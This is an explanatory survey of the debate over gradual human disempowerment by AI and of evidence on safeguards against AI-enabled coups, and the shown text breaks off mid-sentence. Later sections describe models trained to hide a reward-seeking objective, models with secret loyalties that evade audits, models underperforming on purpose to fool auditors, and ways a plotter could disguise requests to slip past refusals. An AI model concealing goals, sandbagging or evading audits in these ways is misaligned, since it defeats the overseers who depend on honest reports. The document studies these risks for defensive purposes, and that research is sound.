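Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) suggests that little work has been done on the problem because people avoid the argument. He observed that specialists tend to assume that some system other than the one under discussion will hold. An economist might accept that wages will collapse but expect democratic governments to share out the profits. A political scientist might worry about democracy but expect people's wealth to keep politicians attentive. Each expectation depends on the other system being secure, but the argument is that both could weaken together.

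Kulveit also noticed people shifting their attention to easier questions. For example, it is easier to ask whether an AI system obeys its user than whether a society full of obedient systems would still serve people. Some people leave work on gradual disempowerment to future AI, which they expect to be better at it. Local incentives also discourage this work. Someone at an AI company, for instance, has little to gain from studying a problem that the company's success could make worse.

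Over two years, Duvenaud asked many people at major AI developers, including founders, what a good future would look like in detail once AI matches humans at everything. Almost none had thought about it much. The closest thing to a plan he found was a checklist by the researcher Sam Bowman, which had almost nothing about power, the state or what people would do.

These are impressions from conversations, and this kind of explanation can make honest disagreement look like avoidance. Some people have reasons for waiting. Tom Davidson, for example, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the problem will be easier to understand once it is under way. Douglas guesses that the hardest theoretical part, a formal account of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's goals, will have to wait for trustworthy AI that can help.

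### Research projects for others to take up

In May 2025 Douglas published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of work he wanted somebody to do. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. According to a later edit, seven had arrived.

The project Douglas most wished he could do himself would produce a set of indicators showing governments how much influence people still have. Whoever took it on would need to choose the indicators, forecast them, and allow for important things that nobody can measure. He saw two political difficulties. A government might benefit from its citizens having less influence, and so have little interest in the results. Once officials start working towards an indicator, they may also improve the number without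 improving what it was supposed to measure.

Another project would test the expectation that property rights will protect everyone. Economic models often assume that these rights will hold, so they can't show what happens if the rights fail. Douglas wants researchers to study when property rights have broken down in the past and build models in which they can break down. The results would help anyone designing a scheme to give citizens shares in AI companies. They might also show that Douglas is wrong to expect the rights to fail by default.

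Duvenaud also asks for historical essays on how power moved between groups. He suggests the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, company rule in India, the Meiji Restoration in Japan, and Norway, an oil-rich country that did not become a rentier state. With these essays, theorists would have mechanisms to work with instead of loose analogies. Duvenaud can already point out that the aristocrats lost their position, but a policymaker would need to know which protections failed them and in what order.

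Another research project would examine how gradual disempowerment interacts with coups and other dangers from AI. Douglas gives the example of a single national AI project, which Forethought also warns about. He guesses that it would make AI systems less likely to escape human control, but might weaken citizens against the state even without a coup. A careful study of such trade-offs would help officials who have to choose one policy for all these risks.

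Some of the projects are technical. Researchers can already simulate hundreds of interacting AI agents, and Douglas wants software that makes such experiments easy to set up. Researchers could use it to study how ideas spread among AI systems, or whether groups of them can get out of arrangements that are bad for everyone. Money has been an obstacle. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, reported that his research group had tried experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing because it needed a lot of engineering and computing power and nobody was funding it.

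Douglas also proposes benchmarks that score how well a model works with a person, which AI developers could use as targets. Developers have many tests of what AI can do alone, and he thinks they build replacements for people partly because replacement is easy to aim at. A research group could start on such a benchmark now, though tests with human participants are expensive.

Douglas acknowledged that almost everything on the list is research, and he expected much of the later work to be building things and pushing for policy changes. When asked about funding priorities, Duvenaud said he thought the risk of AI systems suddenly turning on people was still underfunded, and called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". A funder could reasonably support something else this year without thinking gradual disempowerment is hopeless.

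### Giving everyone an AI representative

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was not convinced by the proposal to make people and AI work better together. He argued that companies already have huge incentives to do this, and that it would do little or nothing to extend the period in which human work is valuable. He also told Douglas that he couldn't form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims. Some of the neglect may therefore have a simpler explanation than the ones Kulveit gave, which is that the theory is unclear to people who have tried to understand it. Douglas conceded that he and his co-authors had not perfectly explained the parts that go beyond competition.

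In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) set out what he would do instead. The intelligence curse is a closely related idea from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who argue that states and companies won't care about people they don't need. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and considered other dangers from AI more important, but his proposals are more specific than most of those in the original paper.

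Greenblatt would give every person an AI representative that was loyal to them and as capable as anyone else's. It could invest their money competitively and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. He thinks that if people had this help early enough, they could use the power they already have to protect themselves, which would solve most of the problem.

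To make this possible, Greenblatt wants governments to require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models in depth, including by retraining them. Other businesses could then compete to offer the versions that best serve users. The AI companies could keep most of their profits and would not have to publish their models. Greenblatt considers publishing them dangerous because somebody might use them to make biological weapons. He compares the rule to the separation of networks from services in telecoms, and to the way different companies have built many web browsers on Chromium. He also wants to push companies to release models more often, so that the public knows what AI can do and its representatives don't fall too far behind the companies' internal systems.

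Laine had not seen the customisation rule before and called it a great idea. Legislators would still need to draft it and decide how to prevent misuse, but they could begin without solving any deep theoretical problem. Greenblatt gave low priority to campaigns for redistribution, open-source AI and research on the alignment of whole civilisations. He argued that representatives could help with that research later if people wanted it done.

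Several readers doubted that representatives would arrive in time. One argued that while AI is still weak, skilled lawyers and officials at large institutions will use it better than ordinary people can, and that ordinary people will have lost their bargaining power by the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters. The same reader asked who would pay for everyone's representative, and how to stop a government from requiring representatives to put its laws first and then rewriting those laws. Another replied that "the powers that be" are not one group, and that rival politicians and companies would often block one another.

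Kulveit answered that companies and governments would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Today a person in a dispute with a large company can still outsmart it, because the company also relies on human brains. But that person's cheap AI would probably lose to a company's best model running with far more computing power. Even if everybody had equally good AI, a company's systems could work together towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives would serve people with different goals.

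Kulveit still prefers a world with personal representatives to one without them, and his paper had recommended something similar. But he thinks people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. Duvenaud was less certain. He wondered whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He said AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, for example, or might find cleverer ways for their countries to threaten one another. Bargaining experiments like the ones Kulveit's group had to cut back could provide some evidence.

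The proposal also depends on the work against coups. A representative secretly loyal to its developer would be worse than none, because it would mislead the person relying on it. Better alignment audits would therefore make Greenblatt's plan safer, even though researchers are developing them mainly for other reasons.

### Attempts at measurement

Researchers have attempted measurement more often than any other part of this work. In his August 2025 interview, Duvenaud mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing. He also described a project to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well they predict what happened next. If they did well, researchers could use the same methods to forecast the effects of policies today.

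The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. But greater use of AI doesn't necessarily mean people have less power, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. If programmers have AI write all their code, they may have given up control, or they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests combining figures on AI use with interviews and other studies of the people who use it.

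In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues including Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) looked for disempowerment in how people actually use AI. According to Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, the study found patterns in conversations with Anthropic's Claude that undermined users' autonomy, and the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This is evidence about individuals rather than institutions, but Sharma and colleagues connect the two through competition. If people working with AI produce things that express different values from what they would have produced alone, and still outcompete everyone else, a growing share of important work could drift away from human values. The study can't show whether that is happening.

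RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* describes decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. In the model, people lose agency as fewer of them belong to such groups, or as AI systems determine which options they get to consider. In the model's end state, one small coalition settles everything. RAND recommends that researchers develop "agency evaluations" to test whether an AI system has these effects, much as they already test systems for capability and safety.

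Even for narrow cases, researchers haven't agreed on what they are trying to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers only military AI and concludes that the field still needs a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that long-running studies might eventually detect a loss of human control before the worst effects, and it repeats three research priorities from the original paper: distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, finding the point beyond which people can no longer recover that influence, and measuring which interventions work. A government that wanted to require human oversight before that point would not yet know where to set the limit.

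## Whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger and whether it can wait

Coups may also have drawn attention first because people think they are more likely or more urgent than gradual disempowerment. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, thinks they are both. He gave his reasons in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after spending a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Jan Kulveit posted a similarly rough reply in the comments, and several others, including one of his co-authors, also commented.

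Davidson sees gradual disempowerment more as a useful way of looking at other dangers than as a separate danger. In the versions he finds convincing, either the AI is misaligned, meaning it doesn't reliably pursue what people want, or a few people end up with power over everyone else. He can imagine all humans losing power even if developers solve alignment, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

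### What the factor of ten compares

Davidson's guess covers only a narrow version of gradual disempowerment. It leaves out futures in which a few owners and officials keep their power while everyone else slowly loses theirs, and futures in which people hand their affairs to AI that is slightly misaligned but isn't trying to take over. Davidson takes both possibilities seriously. He calls the first a route to concentrated power that is importantly different from a coup, though he thinks a coup would concentrate power further. So even if he is right about where gradual disempowerment leads, safeguards against coups wouldn't prevent it. For example, limiting how many robots a general may command wouldn't protect citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes.

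The narrow version also requires developers to solve alignment first. Someone who gives that a 20% chance can't give the narrow version more than 20%, even if they think it would then be inevitable. Davidson wrote that, with fairly well-aligned AI, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI seeking power. A reader pointed out a related problem, which was that AI that well aligned would also be less likely to seek power. Davidson agreed that he had meant to compare gradual disempowerment in futures with fairly well-aligned AI to AI seeking power in all futures.

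Kulveit's first complaint was that "aligned" needed a better definition. He had in mind AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks all humans could still lose power to such AI. He accepts that gradual disempowerment depends on misalignment if "aligned" means that AI does what humanity would want after careful reflection, but that definition makes the claim true by definition. Davidson considered the weaker definition and still disagreed, so their dispute isn't only about what "aligned" means.

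Whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger depends largely on whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the people who nominally run it. If the US government's AI served the government in general, officials would approve decisions they no longer really made. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic to a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see their loss of power coming and change the AI's goals. He also wondered why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

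### Who would own the wealth

Both men expect human wages to stop mattering much. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work. In that model, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, although wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker.

Davidson points out that people would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, they might have little left to save, because anyone could run more copies and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. If they earned more than that, states could tax away over half of it. He accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much. Trammell gives one reason in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, citing the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that large fortunes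 earn higher returns because their owners can hire better managers and reach more investments. Between 1980 and 2010, American universities with bigger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them.

Kulveit's reply on ownership relied on a blog post, Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Beren starts from the English aristocrats whom Duvenaud also mentions, and asks why they didn't buy shares in the new industries. One reason is that investors can't buy a share of everything. Index funds track established companies, but in a technological revolution most of the growth comes from new ones, whose founders often need little outside money. Another is that owners can't charge each user what their property is worth to that user. A landowner who understood farming wouldn't know how much a factory could earn on a particular site, so the industrialist paid less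 than the site was worth to him.

Beren calls this leakage and argues that it compounds. As an example, suppose that all capital grows at the same rate and that a fraction *L* of the new wealth from human-owned capital goes to AI systems, which reinvest it. Each time the economy doubles:

new human share = old human share × (1 − *L*/2)

If *L* is 1%, people who start with everything still own 95% after total wealth doubles ten times. If it is 50%, they own about 6% but are about 58 times richer than at the start. Beren thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, and accepts that nearly everyone might live in abundance while the human share shrinks towards zero.

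The aristocrats, however, lost their position to other humans. For humanity's share to fall in the same way, AI systems would have to own things. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for that, since someone could let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Even Beren thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build AI that acts independently of people. He expects it to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in how much AI does unsupervised. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) criticises economists for leaving AI ownership out of their models and asks them to say whether AI systems own capital in the futures they describe. That is a fair request, but it doesn't show that AI systems will own capital.

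Beren, like Duvenaud, doubts that owners would control businesses they didn't understand, even if AI systems owned nothing. Shareholders already do little more than prevent the worst abuses, and people could lose practical control to AI managers long before they lost formal ownership. Davidson expects AI to invest on people's behalf, as venture capitalists do now, and thinks this would fail only if the AI were quite badly misaligned.

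A commenter who answered for Kulveit while he was on holiday objected that good advice isn't enough, because most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another reader replied that these investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, which seems right. The rules help explain why wealth might concentrate among the people allowed to invest, as Davidson predicted.

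### Whether the state would keep paying

Taxes could keep the human share in the example above from approaching zero. If *L* is still 50%, but the state takes half of whatever AI systems gain and gives it to people, who reinvest it, the human share levels off at two thirds. This depends on the state continuing to collect the money and pass it on.

Kulveit thinks this relies too much on the state, which would have to protect people's property as well as tax AI. He gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over how that money was spent. Officials still collect it in his name, but he no longer has much say over it. Income could similarly go to "humans" in name while they have little say over how it is used.

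Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution would give the state leverage over its citizens, who would need its payments much more than it needed their taxes.

Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state, so he didn't see how that dependence could increase. The reply on Kulveit's behalf was that wages limit the damage when people lose property. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This answers Davidson's question well, because a loss that people can survive today could ruin them if they no longer earn wages.

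Davidson suggests making people's income depend less on yearly political decisions. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, and the law would require them to invest it and spend only the returns. A later government could still change that law. Others have worked on how to share the money, but *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sets aside how states would raise it. One reader thought that taxing AI would be as hard as taxing corporations, since AI systems could pass off their own consumption as a business expense. Davidson agreed that this would avoid the tax.

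### Whether a few leaders could stop it

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the people at the top would lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If alignment were solved, those people could ask truthful AI where events were heading. If they learned that they were about to lose power, they could agree to stop. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep their promises. Davidson asked for a concrete account of how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would fail to do this.

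Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions even today. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more of a servant, and points to how much is done in Britain in the king's name. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent AI takeover. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, though it is still an example of a title outlasting the power that once came with it.

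One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a better answer, because it holds even if leaders get honest advice. A leader might knowingly accept a deal that gives them a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Rivals would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Even if they would all gain by cooperating, they might not agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson expects people to live for a very long time and to become more cautious once their lives are excellent, so he thinks fewer would take such a deal.

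Leaders might also stop wanting to prevent gradual disempowerment. Davidson assumes that people with money will reward culture that is good for them. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he compares people living among much more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can often change the child's mind just by pointing out consequences. Davidson replied that people would own the AI that produced the culture. But the commenter standing in for Kulveit pointed out that the owners of a media company may want clicks more than a well-informed public.

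### Davidson's best argument against his own view

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing story he could in which everyone loses power. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. The AI isn't seeking power, but it is misaligned, and whoever uses it gets ahead. People come to think it's fine for AI to pursue its own projects, and some decide that AI ought to succeed humanity. They prefer AI that doesn't dwell on the losses. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that put over 99% of their effort into things no human values. Davidson supplies several reasons why leaders wouldn't agree to stop:

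- Hundreds of people would have to agree, and some of them think their rivals' beliefs are too bad to allow a deal.
- They aren't going to die, so their selfish reasons to resist are weak.
- One country's AI can't check whether another's will keep a promise without seeing how its developers trained it, and the second country won't allow that in case the inspecting AI passes on its secrets.

He then described a version without misalignment, in which companies know how to make truthful AI but sell AI that flatters its users, because users prefer it. Admitting this would be embarrassing, so the companies start to believe their own marketing, and eventually even their staff have no truthful AI to consult. Governments choose AI that justifies what they already want to do. A few people still look for the truth, but they hold less than 1% of the wealth and lose the important votes.

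Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't think it is a large risk. Companies would have to make AI truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest AI for themselves. He doubted that culture would change as much as the first story describes, because cultural change often happens as older generations die, and in this future they wouldn't. A reader replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch. The second story matters more to the dispute because it is an example of what Davidson's notes otherwise treat as improbable, and it doesn't require any AI system to disobey anyone.

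### Whether the work can wait

Davidson favours leaving work on gradual disempowerment for later, and his argument for this doesn't depend on his factor of ten. By the time a coup or an AI takeover is obvious, he argues, it may be too late to respond, and powerful people or AI systems will resist anyone who tries. He thinks gradual disempowerment would leave more time. People could study it as it happened and use much better AI to design a response, and if everyone were losing power, they would all want to stop it. Someone who accepts this argument would put coups first even if both problems were equally easy to act on.

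Davidson also doubts that slightly misaligned AI would stay that way for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while the problem developed. If they were aligned well enough to help, each improvement would make the next one easier. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows for a third case, in which AI neither helps much nor gets in the way, and finds the idea of gradual disempowerment most useful there.

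In the paper he was criticising, Kulveit and colleagues give a reason not to wait, which is that gradual disempowerment could damage the means by which societies normally correct their mistakes. Citizens who wanted to protest might face security forces whose AI could predict and prevent unrest. The law might become too complicated for them to follow without AI. They might not even recognise the harm. Waiting makes sense only if people learn about the problem faster than they lose the ability to act on it, and nobody has estimated either rate.

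Some people may also not want to stop gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may get richer while their share of influence falls. Davidson's point about incentives is strong for absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the economy looks healthy and people may never become alarmed. Davidson himself thought it more plausible that AI advisers would give too little warning of this kind of loss.

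Disempowerment may also be less gradual than the name suggests. If AI progresses as fast as Forethought fears, it could displace people quickly, leaving fewer years to study the problem. People would have better AI to help them study it, but that would help only if they could trust the AI and still had the power to act on its advice.

In the later exchange, Davidson said that gradual disempowerment would be worth working on while it was happening. Kulveit's co-author thinks it is already happening, citing the race between AI developers as an example. If the co-author is right, then by Davidson's standard it is worth working on now.

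Some of the work, such as developing a general theory of how societies stay aligned with their members, could wait without much harm. Rules about ownership are more urgent, because it is easier to ban AI-owned companies before any of them have money to spend on lobbying. The two sides nearly agree on these rules. Davidson would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any company run by AI, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting the assets that AI can own, although they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

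### What evidence could settle

No observation can show whether a slow drift into oligarchy should count as gradual disempowerment or as power concentration, or how good AI has to be before it counts as aligned. Davidson and Kulveit could only agree on what to call things. They also differ over values. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, and compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard the loss of control as an enormous loss in itself, even if living standards don't fall. Their other disagreements are about facts, and future events could provide evidence on each:

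| Question | Evidence for Davidson | Evidence for Kulveit |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems own wealth? | The law keeps requiring a human owner, and profits reach those owners | AI systems hold assets, or spend growing sums that no person approved |
| Will states share the gains? | Governments protect payments to citizens as revenue from wages falls | Governments cut payments or political rights once they can live on AI revenue |
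| Can leaders coordinate? | Rivals give up a profitable use of AI and can check that others have too | Leaders understand a shared danger and still can't agree on terms |
| Will people have truthful AI? | Companies sell AI that gives unwelcome warnings, and customers choose it | Flattering AI wins the market, and companies use it internally too |

Some possible signs of gradual disempowerment can already be measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI spends without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. As with other measures of AI use, a rise wouldn't by itself mean that people had lost power.

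A better test of whether the problem can wait would be whether people can take decisions back from AI. A public agency might automate a service, find that citizens are worse off, and try to return the work to its staff. If agencies usually manage this within a year or so, there is time to learn from mistakes. If they increasingly find that the staff have gone and nobody else understands the system, waiting is already making the problem harder to fix.

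## How far safeguards against coups have been shown to work

Davidson's reasons for working on coups first would matter much less if the safeguards against them didn't work. Forethought's proposals can be acted on, but it is harder to establish whether they would work, because there has been no AI-enabled coup to test them on. The existing evidence concerns individual safeguards and comes from experiments on audits and refusals, a dispute over a military contract, and the rules on who controls one leading AI company.

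### Audits catch some planted behaviours

Audits are the safeguard with the best experimental evidence. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it, whatever its users wanted, and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. It also mentions an exercise later in 2025 in which auditors who could only send a model messages and read its replies failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

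Tests with four teams and one model reveal little about audits in general, and a team that has learned the answer can't be used again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. These include flattering users, trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it (with sample conversations or with invented documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

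The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It investigated a model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

In the basic version, the agent could write the model's standing instructions and talk to it. Other versions each added one tool. Some tools let the agent prompt the model in unusual ways, such as choosing the first words of its answer or making it write the user's side of the conversation. Others let the agent read or alter the model's internal activity. The agent never got the training data, the training code or a developer's logs, which Forethought wants auditors to see where possible.

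| What the agent had besides conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an existing automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A helper model that made the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that made the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that chose many different openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
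| A tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58% is an average over models that varied greatly in difficulty. With the same tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools. On that group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

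Access to a model's internals helped less than Forethought's emphasis on it might suggest. It improved results on the easiest models and slightly worsened them on the harder ones. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued these false leads. In other cases the agent had useful evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one tool linked a model's internal activity to the format of programming problems, a good clue that it faked solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

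One success is more relevant to secret loyalties because it involved models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. But when a helper model had the target write users' messages, the target produced messages from fictional users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The same method might expose a model that serves a particular chief executive, if that person had featured often enough in its training.

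A real audit would be harder. The agent in AuditBench knew that a behaviour had been planted, and it had ten guesses. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the experiment also couldn't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none. The researchers had developed their tools partly on models with the secret loyalty, and they warn that behaviours added by brief retraining may be easier to find than ones that arise in other ways. But a company could use a much better auditor than Haiku 4.5 and give it the training data. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train open-weight models with secret loyalties that evade audits of their outputs.

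A clean audit is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an army thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and an audit never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5% if the audit catches 58% of secret loyalties, but only to about 8% if it catches 22%. Audits like these might do more to deter a plotter than to reassure an army, because an executive who wanted every new generation of models to be secretly loyal would risk exposure each time.

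### Models refuse some requests for power

A rule against assisting coups is useful only if models follow it. The closest published test appears to be *PowerBench* (2026), by Martorell, Brau and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no earlier evaluation of how models respond to requests that would shift power. The test covers power in general, including in offices and markets, so there is still no good measure of how often models would refuse to help with a coup.

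Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests in which a user asks for help with changing who has power. A third would give the user power at nobody's expense, a third would take power from someone else without giving the user any, and a third would transfer power from someone else to the user. None of the requests specifies a method, so any refusal must be due to something other than the means. The researchers tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on these requests and on 192 others that models might refuse for reasons unrelated to power.

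The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take it. All 24 models followed this order. They also refused more often when more people would lose power. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society.

On average, models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the requests were set in fiction and others concerned academia or the media, where taking power needn't be illegitimate. A model that refused to help any ambitious person would also be useless. The differences between models are more worrying, because a plotter who can choose between them needs only one that will help. The most cautious model refused about 35% of all power-shifting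 requests, and the least cautious refused 1%.

Much of what the researchers measured could also be general caution rather than an objection to power grabs. The models refused the unrelated requests 20.3% of the time, almost as often as requests to take power, and the models that refused most in one category tended to refuse most in the others. But they didn't refuse the unrelated requests more often when those involved larger groups, so they seem to have responded to how many people would lose power.

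Two other results bear on Forethought's scenarios. The odds of a refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This might hinder an executive who delegates a plot to AI systems, unless those systems claim to be human. Models were also somewhat more likely to refuse users who were already powerful, but this effect was detectable only across all three kinds of request combined.

Martorell and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning to measure bias in answers given without deliberation. Models that reason before answering might refuse more or less often. The researchers also sent each request as a single message that made its purpose clear. A competent plotter would disguise the purpose or split the work into harmless-looking parts, and an executive might have access to a version without the usual guardrails. The refusal rates therefore probably overstate how often models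 would refuse such people.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) provides related evidence on requests that serve authoritarian governments. It collected examples from more than 2,100 real influence operations, in which one state tries to manipulate opinion in another, and asked 17 models to help, framing the request in four ways. Most of the models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. Propaganda aimed at foreigners differs from a coup, but developers have had years to train models against disinformation. If that training still fails some of the time, a newly written rule about coups probably will too.

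### A contract limit met a customer with other suppliers

Forethought considers contracts between AI companies and governments an especially tractable safeguard. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense has since tested this idea. The disputed limits barred the department from using Anthropic's model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. They weren't written to prevent coups, but both uses would help someone trying to hold a country by force.

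Anthropic had already accepted a good deal of military and intelligence work, including offensive cyber operations, and in July 2025 it won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not technically enforce the two limits and had no direct view of how the department used its model. The government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but the scoring system couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores, so it might never have known if the department had broken the limits.

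In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law wasn't written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

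Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The department cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic could no longer limit what the department did with AI, whatever that deal allowed.

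Anthropic sued over the punishment, and the courts disagreed. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. But she wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't oblige the department to accept the company's limits.

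In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic had refused to allow the two uses. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. Unlike contractual limits, coup safeguards trained into a model don't depend on the customer's good faith, but a military has more reason to object to them.

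In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September decision stands, the next company to insist on limits will know that it could lose much more than one contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

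The limits forced officials who wanted unrestricted use to demand it from people who could refuse, and the argument ended up in newspapers and open court. Automation could otherwise remove this kind of obstacle from government. But the limits didn't give Anthropic a veto, because a government with several suppliers can more easily replace one that refuses. This is a difficulty for Forethought's agenda, which recommends having several suppliers as protection against secret loyalties. Contract limits would be stronger if every supplier insisted on the same ones, or if a legislature wrote them into law.

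### Who can stop the people in charge

Safeguards against insiders have a similar weakness, because many rely on the company's leaders to restrain themselves. Separate teams and code reviews can stop a rogue engineer, but stopping a chief executive requires someone who has the authority to overrule or dismiss them and who finds out in time that there is reason to use it.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 provides a detailed example of who has that authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how it divides control:

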